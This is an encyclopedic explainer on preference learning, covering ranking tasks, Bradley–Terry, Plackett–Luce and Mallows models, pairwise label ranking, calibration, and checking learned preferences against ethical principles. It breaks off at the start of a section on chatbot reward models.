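# Preference learning: inferring user and moral preferences from data and checking them against ethical principles

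## What a preference model is and how it is learned

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that infers what people prefer from examples of what they chose, ranked, rated or clicked on. The result is a preference model, a rule that predicts which of several options a person or group would rank higher. Search engines use such models to order web pages, and online shops use them to recommend products. Researchers have also fitted them to moral judgements, such as which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Much of the mathematics comes from economics and statistics and is older than machine learning.

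### Evidence about one person's preferences

Suppose Alice can get to work by train, bicycle, bus or car, and an observer wants to predict which of any two options she prefers. The four options make six pairs, and the kind of data the observer has determines how many of those six preferences they can infer.

| Record | Example | What follows about the six pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | On Monday Alice takes the train | Train above bicycle, bus and car; nothing about the other three pairs |
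| Ranking | Alice lists train, bicycle, bus, car | All six pairs |
| Rating | Alice gives the train 5 stars, the bicycle 4, the bus 4 and the car 2 | Five pairs, and a tie between bicycle and bus |
| Click | A travel app lists car, bus, train, bicycle, and Alice taps the train | Train above its neighbours, bus and bicycle, if she looked at them |

A pairwise comparison is a judgement that one option is better than another. Many learning methods work on comparisons, whatever form the original data took. Clicks are the easiest data to collect because the user does nothing extra, but treating a click as a comparison requires an assumption. According to Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's 2010 book *Preference Learning*, the usual assumption is that users prefer the page they clicked on to nearby pages they didn't click. Ratings are hard to compare across people, since one person's four stars may be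 another's three. For this reason, Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz's 2012 conference tutorial, also titled *Preference Learning*, separates absolute evidence, where a person assesses one option at a time, from relative evidence, where a person compares options.

Preference models also differ in what they predict. A model may predict Alice's choice on Tuesday, her ranking of all four options, the ranking a stranger of her age and occupation would give, or where she would rank an electric scooter she has never tried.

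### Preference relations and utility functions

Alice's comparisons together form a preference relation, which records which option she prefers in each pair she has compared. Her preferences need not be consistent. She might prefer the train to the bus, the bus to the bicycle, and the bicycle to the train. A relation is transitive if A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B ranks above C, so these three preferences are not transitive. A total order is a transitive relation that ranks every pair without ties, so it can be written as a ranked list. A partial order is also transitive but may leave some pairs uncompared. For example, Alice might prefer the train to the car and have no view on how the bicycle compares with either.

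A utility function gives each option a number, and a higher number means that Alice prefers the option more. Numbers are handier than lists of comparisons, since sorting them produces a ranking at once. But not every relation has a utility function. For a finite set of options there is an exact condition, which Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out in two parts. The relation must be asymmetric, so that Alice never puts A above B and also B above A. It must also be negatively transitive: if A is not better than B, and B is not better than C, then A is not better than C. (Infinite sets need further conditions.)

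Numbers can't represent either of Alice's awkward cases. In her cycle, the train's number would have to be larger than the bus's, the bus's larger than the bicycle's, and the bicycle's larger than the train's, which is impossible. In her partial order, she ranks the train above the car, so the train's number must be larger than the car's. But she doesn't rank the train above the bicycle, so the train's number can't be larger than the bicycle's, and she doesn't rank the bicycle above the car, so the bicycle's number can't be larger than the car's. It follows that the train's number can't be larger than the car's, which contradicts her ranking.

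When the condition holds, a simple way to build a utility function is to assign each option the number of options it beats. If Alice ranks train, bicycle, bus, car, from best to worst, their utilities are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The numbers 100, 7, 6.9 and −40 would work equally well because they give the same order. Economists call such utilities ordinal because only their order carries information. A 3 for the train and a 1 for the bus don't mean that Alice likes the train three times as much.

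People who cannot rank two options may be weighing several things at once. Suppose Alice cares about speed and cost. The train is faster than the bicycle, the bicycle is cheaper than the train, and the car is both slower and more expensive than the train. Her shortlist leaves out the car but includes the other two, because neither beats the other on both counts. Benavoli and Azzimonti cite a theorem by the economist Hervé Moulin that a set of hidden preference orders, each with its own utility function, can explain a person's shortlists in this way exactly when three conditions hold. First, an option on the shortlist stays there when other options are removed from the menu. Second, an option shortlisted from each of two menus is also shortlisted from the combined menu. Third, removing rejected options from the menu never adds new ones to the shortlist.

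### Three ranking tasks

By 2010 researchers had introduced several ranking problems but had not agreed on what to call them. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier proposed three names, based on the form of the training data and what the learner has to rank.

Label ranking learns to predict how a person would order a fixed, finite set of options, called labels. The training data describe people (or situations) by features such as age, education and occupation, and include some pairwise comparisons between labels for each person. The comparisons can be incomplete, so one commuter may contribute four and another only one. The learned function takes a new person's features and returns an order of all the labels. A transport planner could use it to predict how a new resident would rank train, bicycle, bus and car. Ordinary classification, where each example has one correct label, is the special case in which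 that label ranks above all the rest.

The Kendall distance between a predicted ranking and the true one is the number of pairs of options they put in opposite order. If Alice's true ranking is train, bicycle, bus, car, and a model predicts bicycle, train, car, bus, the distance is 2, because the model reverses train and bicycle, and bus and car, but orders the other four pairs correctly. With four options, the distance can range from 0 to 6, where 6 is a complete reversal. If only Alice's favourite matters, a better measure is the position error, which is how many places below the top the prediction puts her favourite. Here the position error is 1. A second model that predicts train, car, bicycle, bus also has a Kendall distance of 2, but its position error is 0, so which model is better depends on how the ranking will be used.

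In instance ranking, the training items come in ordered classes. A conference, for example, might have past submissions labelled reject, weak reject, weak accept or accept. Training produces a function that orders new papers from best to worst, usually by scoring each one and sorting by score. An error is a pair in which a paper from a lower class is ranked above a paper from a higher one. With only two classes, the usual measure is the share of pairs in the right order, called the AUC (area under the ROC curve). If a model ranks four papers in the order accept, reject, accept, reject, then three of the four pairs of an accepted and a rejected paper are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75.

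Object ranking learns from comparisons between items that have their own features, without classes or a fixed list of options. For example, someone might say "I prefer this dish to that one", where the features are ingredients and cooking methods. The learned function can order any set of dishes, including dishes that nobody has compared. The standard example is ranking search results. The Kendall distance works here too, but the sets are often large and people seldom look past the first ten results, so practitioners tend to use measures that focus on the top of the list, such as the share of relevant pages among those ten.

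The encyclopedia entry *Learning from preferences* distinguishes label ranking, where the options are fixed and preferences vary from person to person, from object ranking, where the preferences are fixed and the options vary. When a city introduces electric scooters, an object-ranking model that uses speed, price and comfort can rank them immediately, but a label-ranking model cannot, because it represents each option only by name.

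### Four ways to learn a preference model

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier also sorted the methods into four families. In principle any of them can serve for any of the three tasks.

The most direct method is to learn a utility function. Nobody observes Alice's utilities, so the learner treats each comparison as a constraint, so that "train above bus" becomes u(train) − u(bus) > 0. It searches for a function that satisfies as many of the constraints as possible. Benavoli and Azzimonti give an example about home heating. Their subject has three favourite temperatures, for exercising, working and relaxing, and compares 19 of the 120 possible pairs of temperatures between 10 and 25 °C. The learner has to recover a curve with three peaks from those answers. They use a Gaussian process, which starts with a probability distribution over curves and narrows it as the answers come in, so it also gives an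 estimate of the remaining uncertainty. In 1989 the computer scientist Gerald Tesauro trained a neural network on pairs of game positions in which the better one was marked. The network had two identical halves, and after training, one half alone could score a single position. Reward models, which score chatbot answers, work in much the same way.

Another approach is to learn the preference relation directly, without scores, as a function that takes two options and predicts which one ranks higher. This makes training simpler, because each comparison can be used as an example for an ordinary yes-or-no classifier. Turning the predictions into a ranking is harder, because they may not be transitive, and if they contain a cycle, no ranking agrees with all of them. Finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest predictions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it quickly for every large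 set. In practice, simple voting among the pairwise predictions often comes close, and ranking by pairwise comparison, the best-known version of this approach for label ranking, uses it. A learned relation is also more general than a utility function, because it can leave some pairs uncompared, while a utility function puts every option on one scale.

The third family assumes a structure in advance. For example, flats with four yes-or-no features (balcony, lift, garden and parking) come in 16 kinds, which can be ranked in 16!, or about 20 trillion, ways. If we assume that the tenant decides lexicographically, looking at the most important feature first and moving to the next only to break a tie, there are 24 ways to order the features and 2 possible directions for each of the four, which leaves 24 × 16 = 384 rankings. A few comparisons can rule out many of these. But the assumption is often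 false. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier give the counterexample of a diner who wants red wine with meat and white with fish, so no fixed order of wines fits. CP-nets were designed to express such conditional preferences.

Finally, one can make almost no assumptions and predict from similar cases. To predict Alice's ranking, find the few people in the data who resemble her most and combine their rankings. If three such commuters answer train–bicycle–bus–car, bicycle–train–bus–car and train–bus–bicycle–car, the average positions are 1.33 for the train, 2 for the bicycle, 2.67 for the bus and 4 for the car, so the predicted ranking is train–bicycle–bus–car. The method relies on people with similar features ranking alike. If the features leave out what drives the choice, such as whether Alice can ride a bicycle, these people's rankings are a poor guide to hers.

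### Choices as probabilities

Real people do not choose the same way every time. Random utility models allow for this by adding noise to each option's score at the moment of choice, so that the better option usually wins but sometimes loses. One standard assumption about the noise leads to the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952. Each option i has a positive weight θᵢ, and the probability that a person chooses i over j is

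P(i over j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

It is common to write the weight as θᵢ = exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ is the option's score. Then only the gap between the two scores matters:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))).

For a gap of 1, exp(−1) is about 0.368, so the option with the higher score has a 1/1.368, or about 73%, chance of winning. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Learning uses the formula in reverse, to estimate the gap from observed choices. If Alice took the train rather than the bus on 73 mornings out of 100, the best-fitting gap is ln(73/27), or about 0.99. With many options, a computer searches for the scores that make the full set of observed comparisons most probable.

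These scores carry more information than ordinal utilities do. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but doubling every score raises a 73% chance of choosing an option to 88%. The gap between two scores measures how reliably a person picks one option over the other, not how strongly they feel about the choice. For example, someone may buy the same brand of salt every time and hardly care about it.

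The Plackett–Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. Imagine that Alice fills in her list from the top, each time picking among the options still left with a probability proportional to their weights. For three options:

P(A, then B, then C) = θA/(θA + θB + θC) × θB/(θB + θC) × θC/θC.

With weights of 5 for the train, 3 for the bicycle and 2 for the bus, the ranking train, bicycle, bus has probability 5/10 × 3/5 × 1 = 0.30. The reverse ranking has probability 2/10 × 3/8 × 1 = 0.075. With two options the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) presents this model alongside an alternative, the Mallows model, which uses the Kendall distance. The Mallows model has one central ranking, and the probability of any other ranking shrinks by a constant factor for each pair that it reverses.

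A well-known weakness of Plackett–Luce is its assumption that the odds between two options never depend on what else is on offer. Suppose Alice takes the train and the bus equally often, and the bus company then paints half its red buses blue. If a modeller enters red and blue buses as separate options, each with the old weight, the predicted share of the train drops from a half to a third, although the paint changed nothing that Alice cares about. A model's probabilities can also be poorly calibrated. A model is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives an option a 73% chance, people pick that option about 73% of the time. Thies and colleagues tested popular label-ranking models and found that many were poorly calibrated.

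### Tastes, moral preferences and stated principles

The same formulas apply whether Alice is comparing trains with buses or deciding whose life to save, but the two kinds of preference differ. A taste concerns what is good or pleasant for Alice herself. A moral preference is her ordering of the possible actions in a moral dilemma. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for cases where the choice could seriously harm other people and the person means to be impartial. A volunteer who decides which of two strangers should get a kidney, for example, gains nothing either way.

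Modellers still write down a utility function for that volunteer. The term can mislead readers who know "utility" from ethics, where utilitarianism is the view that the right action produces the most good overall. Here, a utility function only reproduces an ordering. Keswani and colleagues point out that it can equally well describe someone who gives weight to a patient's past misbehaviour, which a strict utilitarian would count only for its consequences.

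Researchers disagree about how far moral preferences are consistent enough to model. Keswani and colleagues cite moral psychology research showing that people's first few answers to dilemmas can conflict, and that the same person may decide similar cases differently. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* reports more consistency in moral intuitions. Each subject faced 21 scenarios, and the researchers looked for violations, in which a subject's answers stated or implied both that x felt more right than y and that y felt at least as right as x. A subject could commit up to 152 violations, while someone who always maximised a well-behaved "rightness function" would commit none. Both findings can be true, because a person may answer coherently within one set of related scenarios and still change her mind while getting used to an unfamiliar kind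 of dilemma.

A stated principle is an ethical rule or priority that people have written down, rather than one inferred from choices. One person's user preferences, moral preferences and stated principles can conflict. Alice may want the last hospital bed for her brother, believe on reflection that a sicker stranger should have it, and work at a hospital whose written rule is first come, first served. A preference model trained on what she does, one trained on her answers to dilemmas, and the hospital's rule could then each select a different patient.

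### How a perfect prediction can break a principle

Suppose a manager compares job applicants two at a time, 1,000 pairs in all. In 960 pairs she picks the more experienced applicant. In the other 40 the two have equal experience, and she always picks the one whose name sounds less foreign. Her company has a written principle that names must not count. A model that uses experience and names can predict all 1,000 choices. A model that uses experience alone has to guess on the 40 ties, so it will get about 980 right. Anyone who selects models by accuracy will choose the one that discriminates, and more data or a better algorithm would not change that, because the goal is to match her choices. The two models differ in accuracy by only about two percentage points, even though the one that uses names breaks the principle in every tie.

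A model can also learn to reward age when the manager is not at fault. If the more experienced applicant in every recorded pair was also the older one, a model that rewards age predicts her choices as well as a model that rewards experience. Their predictions differ only when a younger applicant has more experience. We can't tell from the recorded comparisons which model reflects her reasons because, as *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) emphasises, a preference ordering does not represent why a person holds it.

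*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) argues that a prescription such as "you ought not to lie" can't be derived solely from descriptions such as "many people find bluffing to be okay". Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy. Adding the premise that machines ought to reflect the preferences people display would close the gap, but it would also admit bad preferences, including the small but significant amount of cheating in most people's behaviour. If trainers remove the cheating from the data, the standard comes from their own principles, which they need to spell out and defend. Economists who discount choices made under addiction likewise need a view of what is good for people before they can decide which choices to ignore. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that agreed normative standards should replace preferences as the basic standard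 for AI systems.

When a learned preference conflicts with a written principle, the principle may be the one that is wrong. "First come, first served" is easy to state and check, but a volunteer who departs from it to save a patient with days to live may have noticed something the drafters forgot. Principles are also often too general to settle specific choices. A rule that doctors should consider both urgency and expected benefit doesn't specify how much weight to give each, but a model could learn those weights from a few hundred comparisons between patients.

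## Predicting a person's ranking of fixed options from pairwise comparisons

Suppose a city has asked 1,000 commuters to compare train, bicycle, bus and car, and wants to predict how a newcomer, Ben, would rank the four. This is called label ranking, because the options are fixed while the people vary. Most commuters compared only two or three pairs, and some contradicted themselves. *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2003) proposed splitting the task into one yes-or-no problem for each pair of options. *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2008) developed the theory of this method, called ranking by pairwise comparison, and tested it against alternatives.

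### One classifier for each pair

The method has four steps.

1. Build a training set for each pair of options. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so four options give six sets. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus adds one example to the train–bus set: her features, such as age and distance to work, with the label 1. A commuter who prefers the bus adds an example with the label 0. Anyone who never compared the two adds nothing to this set.
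2. Train one classifier on each set. Any method for yes-or-no questions will do, ideally one that outputs a probability.
3. Run all six classifiers on Ben's features. If the train–bus classifier returns 0.7, he prefers the train with probability 0.7 and the bus with probability 0.3.
4. Give each option i the score S(i) = Σ P(i over j), summed over all the other options j, and sort the options by score.

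The last step is called weighted voting. Each classifier has one vote, which it splits between its two options.

Fifteen options need 105 classifiers, but the total amount of training data doesn't grow with the number of classifiers, because each comparison goes into only one training set. If 1,000 commuters compare three pairs each, all the classifiers together learn from 3,000 examples. Splitting the data can also reduce training time. If a learner's running time grows with the square of the number of examples, six sets of 500 take 6 × 250,000 = 1.5 million units of time, while a single set of 3,000 takes 9 million. The drawback is storage, since the number of classifiers grows with the square of the number of options.

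### When the predictions form a cycle

The separate classifiers can contradict one another. With the car left out, for example, they might give Ben a 0.9 probability of preferring the train to the bicycle, 0.6 for the bicycle over the bus, and 0.6 for the bus over the train. These preferences form a cycle, and the votes add up as follows.

| Option | Against train | Against bicycle | Against bus | Score |
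|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train | – | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Bus | 0.6 | 0.4 | – | 1.0 |
| Bicycle | 0.1 | – | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The predicted ranking is train, bus, bicycle. It agrees with the confident prediction, train over bicycle, but contradicts the other two, bicycle over bus and bus over train. The ranking train, bicycle, bus would have contradicted only one prediction, bus over train, so weighted voting doesn't always produce the ranking that contradicts the fewest predictions.

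### Which error the votes minimise

Voting minimises the expected squared error in the options' positions. If Ben's true ranking is train, bicycle, bus and the model predicts train, bus, bicycle, two options are each one place off, so the error is 1 + 1 = 2. A complete reversal of three options has an error of 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. Spearman's rank correlation is the same measure rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

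The proof by Hüllermeier and colleagues is short. An option's position is one plus the number of options above it. Its average position over all the rankings Ben might hold is therefore one plus the sum of the probabilities that each other option beats it. This equals m − S(i), so a higher score means an average position nearer the top. The best guess at an uncertain number under squared error is its average. These averages are usually fractions and a ranking needs whole positions, but the closest fit is to put the options in order of their averages, which is the same as sorting them by score.

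The theorem assumes that every classifier's probability is correct, which Hüllermeier and colleagues admit is a relatively strong assumption. It fails for Ben, whose three probabilities add up to 2.1. Any one ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements in a cycle, so the true probabilities can't add up to more than 2, and at least one of his classifiers must be wrong. In the researchers' experience, separately trained classifiers seldom break this constraint.

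If we lower the 0.9 to 0.8, the sum is exactly 2 and the assumption can hold. Only one set of chances then fits the three probabilities:

| Ranking | Chance that Ben holds it | Expected squared error if predicted | Expected Kendall distance if predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, bus, bicycle | 0% | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Train, bicycle, bus | 40% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Bus, train, bicycle | 40% | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Bicycle, bus, train | 20% | 4.8 | 1.6 |

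The scores are now 1.2 for the train, 1.0 for the bus and 0.8 for the bicycle, so voting still predicts train, bus, bicycle. This ranking has the lowest squared error of all, but Ben certainly doesn't hold it. It is a compromise between rankings he might hold, which may be fine for planning bus routes, but not if someone will read the output as Ben's own opinion.

Election theorists call this rule the Borda count, in which a voter's first choice out of m gets m − 1 points, the second m − 2, and so on. Ranking by pairwise comparison shares its best-known oddity, which is that an option can beat every other one head-to-head and still lose. Suppose 55 voters rank train, bicycle, bus and 45 rank bicycle, bus, train. The train beats each rival by 55 to 45, but the bicycle wins the count by 145 points to 110.

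A user who wants to minimize the number of reversed pairs, called the Kendall distance, can keep the same classifiers and change only the final step, but that step is much harder. The options can be drawn as points, with arrows between them weighted by the classifiers' probabilities. A ranking puts the points in a line, and every arrow that points backwards contradicts it. Finding the ranking with the least total weight on backward arrows is called the feedback arc set problem. Voting can score each option on its own, but here the right place for one option depends on the places of the others, because there are several ways to break each cycle and one arrow may belong to many cycles. Noga Alon published a proof in 2006 that the problem is NP-hard even when every pair of points has an arrow.

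A computer can try all 720 rankings of six options, but fifteen options have 1.3 trillion. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Tutorial on Preference Learning*, present a greedy shortcut that comes within a factor of two of the optimum. It repeatedly picks the option whose votes for most exceed its votes against, counting only comparisons with options still unranked. With Ben's original numbers, it picks the train first (1.3 for, 0.7 against), then the bicycle, because the bicycle beats the bus with probability 0.6. The resulting ranking contradicts one prediction, whereas the ranking from voting contradicted two.

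### Rival methods

Constraint classification, developed by Sariel Har-Peled and colleagues, avoids cycles by learning a utility function for each option. Each function is a weighted sum of the person's features. With two features, distance and age, and four options, there are eight weights to learn. A 40-year-old who lives 12 km from work and prefers the train to the bus gives the constraint u_train − u_bus > 0. This constraint can be represented by a list of eight numbers: 12 and 40 in the train's places, −12 and −40 in the bus's places, and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying each number by its corresponding weight and adding the results gives u_train − u_bus. Learning to rank then becomes a single yes-or-no classification problem of finding weights that make all such sums positive, which any standard linear classifier can attempt.

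Because the method sorts options by numeric score, its output is always a consistent ranking. But the scores are linear functions, so the method can't represent a preference for the bicycle over the train only between 2 and 8 km. The difference between two linear functions can't be positive in that range and negative on both sides. Ranking by pairwise comparison can use a more flexible classifier, such as a decision tree, for that pair.

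Another approach fits a probability model to the people who resemble Ben. Cheng, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009), in *Decision Tree and Instance-Based Learning for Label Ranking*, used the Mallows model. If d is a ranking's Kendall distance from the central ranking, then

P(ranking) = exp(−θd) / φ(θ).

Here θ measures how tightly rankings cluster around the centre, and φ(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With three options and θ = 1, the central ranking has a probability of about 49%. Each of the two rankings with one reversed pair has about 18%, each of the two with two reversed pairs has about 7%, and the complete reversal has about 2%. With θ = 0, all six rankings are equally likely.

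Cheng and colleagues' nearest-neighbour version finds the commuters most similar to Ben and estimates the centre and θ from their rankings. The most likely centre is the ranking with the smallest total Kendall distance to theirs. Finding it is the same NP-hard problem as before, so the algorithm approximates the centre with a Borda count. If a neighbour has ranked only some of the options, the algorithm fills in the rest in the most probable way given the current centre, recomputes the centre, and repeats until the centre stops changing. A high estimate of θ means that the neighbours agree, which makes the prediction more reliable.

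The same paper also presents a decision-tree method. Each split divides the commuters by the question, such as "more than 8 km from work?", that gives the highest average θ in the two resulting groups. Splitting stops when the rankings in a group are consistent or the group is too small. Each final group has its own ranking, and anyone can see which questions lead to it. In the 2009 experiments the trees were smaller than expected, but with enough data the nearest-neighbour version was significantly more accurate than both the trees and constraint classification.

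Incomplete rankings are hard to handle with the Mallows model. If a commuter ranks three options out of ten, the probability of her answer is a sum over all 604,800 ways to complete it. Cheng, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Label Ranking Methods based on the Plackett-Luce Model*, therefore switched to Plackett–Luce, which builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing the next option. Under that model, the probability of her answer is a product of three fractions that involve only the options she ranked. One version of their method fits the options' weights to a person's nearest neighbours, and another makes the logarithm of each weight a linear function of the person's features. Prediction is also easy, because sorting the options by weight gives the best ranking for virtually every common measure of error, including the Kendall distance. But this convenience comes from the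 model's assumptions, which also rule out cycles in which each option beats the next more than half the time, so the model cannot fit the 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6 in Ben's second example.

### The experiments of 2008 to 2010

In their 2008 experiments, Hüllermeier and colleagues used ten data sets, none of which contained human preferences. They made five from ordinary classification data, such as measurements of iris flowers from three species. They trained a simple classifier (naive Bayes) on the data and ranked the species for each flower by the probabilities the classifier gave. The other five came from yeast genetics. Each of 2,465 genes stood in for a person, and the options were the 4 to 11 moments at which biologists had measured the gene's activity, ranked from highest to lowest.

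The main measure was Kendall's tau, which rescales the Kendall distance so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 is a complete reversal. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.6 means 80% are right. The table gives results for five of the ten data sets. The log-linear method also learns one linear utility function per option, but with a different algorithm.

| Data set | Examples | Options | Tau, pairwise comparison | Tau, constraint classification | Tau, log-linear | Training time in seconds (same order) |
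|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 150 | 3 | 0.885 | 0.836 | 0.818 | 0.02 / 0.05 / 0.8 |
| Wine | 178 | 3 | 0.921 | 0.933 | 0.942 | 0.06 / 0.02 / 0.6 |
| Vowel sounds | 528 | 11 | 0.647 | 0.623 | 0.601 | 0.9 / 12 / 36 |
| Yeast, "spo" | 2,465 | 11 | 0.140 | 0.138 | 0.132 | 11 / 344 / 62 |
| Yeast, "diau" | 2,465 | 7 | 0.332 | 0.330 | 0.321 | 4 / 84 / 27 |

Pairwise comparison had the highest tau on six of the ten data sets, and the fast version of constraint classification shown here had the highest on three. Most of the gaps between the two were smaller than the variation between test runs, and the researchers judged the methods about equal. Their speeds differed much more clearly. A slower version of constraint classification, which used a support vector machine, needed more than seven days on the "spo" data. Accuracy depended far more on the data set than on the method. Every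 method in the table put over 90% of the iris pairs in the right order but only about 57% of the "spo" pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

The researchers also deleted options from the training rankings at random. Accuracy fell slowly for all three methods, though pairwise comparison was somewhat more sensitive than the others, probably because it has more classifiers to fit. The methods learned about as much from a few complete rankings as from a larger number of partial ones with the same total number of comparisons. This suggests that survey designers lose little by asking many people a few questions each.

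Two years later there was still no standard benchmark, so Cheng and colleagues again converted other data, using 16 datasets with 3 to 16 options and 150 to 40,769 examples. They found the Plackett–Luce methods highly competitive in accuracy, especially when the training rankings were incomplete. These studies showed that the algorithms can recover an ordering from features, but couldn't test whether a person's age and occupation help much in predicting what they want.

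### Can the probabilities be trusted?

Accuracy measures depend only on the predicted order. Someone acting on the prediction may also need to know whether Ben is 90% or 55% likely to prefer the train. Thies and colleagues define several standards for whether such probabilities are calibrated when the outcome is a whole ranking.

Full-ranking calibration is the strictest of the three standards. Among people whose predicted probabilities match for every possible ranking, each ranking must occur as often as predicted. Sub-ranking calibration considers only k of the options at a time, so with k = 2 it requires only that the probabilities for each pair be right. Top-k calibration requires the probabilities for the first k places, including their order, to be right. Thies and colleagues proved that a model with full-ranking calibration meets both of the other standards. The reverse is false, and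 in general neither weaker standard guarantees the other.

Two of their small counterexamples show why. In the table, all six rankings are equally common in reality, and two models get the probabilities wrong in different ways. (The original has numbered items instead of means of transport.)

| | Reality | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train, bicycle, bus | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Train, bus, bicycle | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
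| Bicycle, train, bus | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Bicycle, bus, train | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Bus, train, bicycle | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Bus, bicycle, train | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| *Train above bicycle* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| *Bicycle in first place* | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Model A predicts the correct probability for every pair because its errors cancel out, but it gives the bicycle only half its true probability of coming first. Model B predicts the correct first-place probabilities but gets every pair wrong, and it gives no probability to three rankings that half the population holds. A planner should check top-1 calibration to learn which service people would pick first, and the pairwise probabilities to choose between two particular services.

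Each standard also has a weaker version that applies to one ranking at a time. Suppose a model gives the ranking train, bicycle, bus a 30% chance in each of two equally large age groups, but the true figures are 20% and 40%. If the model's other predictions differ between the groups, it fails the strict standard, which requires its predictions to be right for each group separately. It still passes the weaker version, because the true average across everyone given a 30% prediction is 30%.

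The main experiments used this weaker version and two data sets of real preferences. In the *political* data, 170 people ranked six German parties, and the features were 46 survey answers, such as how conservative they considered the CDU/CSU. The *movies* data rank 15 films for each of 602 people by star rating. A star scale has at most ten steps, so some of the order among 15 films must come from tie-breaking rather than from the viewer. The researchers measured expected calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and actual frequency across groups of similar predictions. If a model predicts 80% in a group of cases and the event happens in 70% of them, the gap is 0.1.

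Ranking by pairwise comparison was the best calibrated method on pairs. Plackett–Luce and Mallows were generally poorly calibrated on both data sets. A neural network that treated each whole ranking as a separate class was well calibrated in some tests and poorly calibrated in others, including on pairs. When the researchers converted the pairwise probabilities into Plackett–Luce weights to get a probability for every full ranking, much of the good calibration disappeared.

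The comparison was not quite even, because the pairwise classifiers went through Platt scaling, a standard correction that adjusts a classifier's outputs to match observed frequencies. This probably accounts for part of their lead. The Mallows model in these tests used a single central ranking for everybody, so its poor result is weak evidence about the 2009 version, which estimates a central ranking for each person from their neighbours.

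The error measure is also uninformative for long rankings. Fifteen films have 1.3 trillion possible rankings, and the data contain only 260 of them. Nearly every predicted probability is tiny, so the gaps between predicted and observed frequencies are tiny however bad the model is. Even when Thies and colleagues counted only the rankings that make up 95% of the observed cases, the error was close to zero. They advise starting with pairs and moving on to triples only if the model passes on pairs. An error above 0.1 on pairs is enough to call a model uncalibrated for longer rankings too.

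They then applied top-1 calibration to chatbot reward models on RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with four answers, one of them correct. Plackett–Luce turns a reward model's four scores into each answer's probability of being the best. Better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but not always, so a leaderboard based on accuracy alone can rank a model highly even though its confidence is unreliable. The link between calibration and accuracy was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. The researchers suggest this is because an answer can be more or less safe, so confidence can rise gradually with quality, while one mistake can make a mathematical answer worthless.

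### Explaining a neural ranker with logical rules

A calibrated probability doesn't show what drives a prediction. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, tried to extract readable rules from neural networks that predict taste in food. They surveyed 54 people about 100 popular recipes from an Italian cookery website. Each person sorted 21 recipes in three overlapping lists of ten, which gave 210 pairs per person. The researchers used the overlaps to find pairs whose order was unclear, and labelled these "uncertain". The paper calls the task label ranking, but it is closer to object ranking in Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier's terms, because the recipes have features such as ingredients and difficulty.

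The researchers trained a separate network for each person to predict whether the first recipe in a pair was better, worse or uncertain. On new pairs the networks were right 83% of the time on average. A program called ILASP, which learns logical rules from examples, then looked for a short set of rules that reproduced a network's answers. It never needed the person's own answers, only the network's predictions on sampled pairs. One set of learned rules reads, in order of priority:

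1. In first courses, the less dairy the better.
2. The less stewing the better.
3. The more difficult the recipe the better.
4. The more meat the better.
5. The more vegetables the better.

The rules work lexicographically. For example, if neither of two recipes is a first course, neither involves stewing and both are equally difficult, the one with more meat ranks higher. Such rules are easy to follow but can't express a trade-off, such as accepting a little dairy in exchange for a lot of meat.

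Fossemò and colleagues measured fidelity, the share of pairs on which the rules and the network agree, and found it was about 70% for the ten people with the most accurate networks. A coin toss between the two recipes would match the network at most half the time, so the rules capture a good part of its behaviour. Running time was an obstacle because it grew exponentially with the number of rules allowed. Dropping the less informative features before the search cut the time by half or more and slightly improved fidelity.

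The survey also asked people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they liked recipes with each class of ingredients, such as pork or dry pasta, and with each cooking method. The researchers used these ratings to build a second version of each rule set, with the same features but the person's stated directions and priorities, and checked how often the two versions picked the same recipe. This check compares the rules with what the person says about their own taste, while fidelity only shows whether the rules describe the network.

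The researchers hope that such rules will expose prejudice in a trained model. If a model that ranks job applicants yielded the rule "the more foreign the name, the worse", an auditor would have strong grounds to investigate. Finding no such rule would be much weaker evidence that the model is fair. The hiring manager imagined earlier let names decide only 40 choices in 1,000, and a rule set that is wrong about 300 pairs in 1,000 could easily miss those 40.

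## Scoring chatbot answers with a model learned from human comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and a chatbot's answer and returns a numerical score. Developers fit the model to people's comparisons of answers, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The model has to order answers that nobody has compared, which makes this an example of what Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier call object ranking, and the largest use of it today.

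### From backgammon and clicks to chatbots

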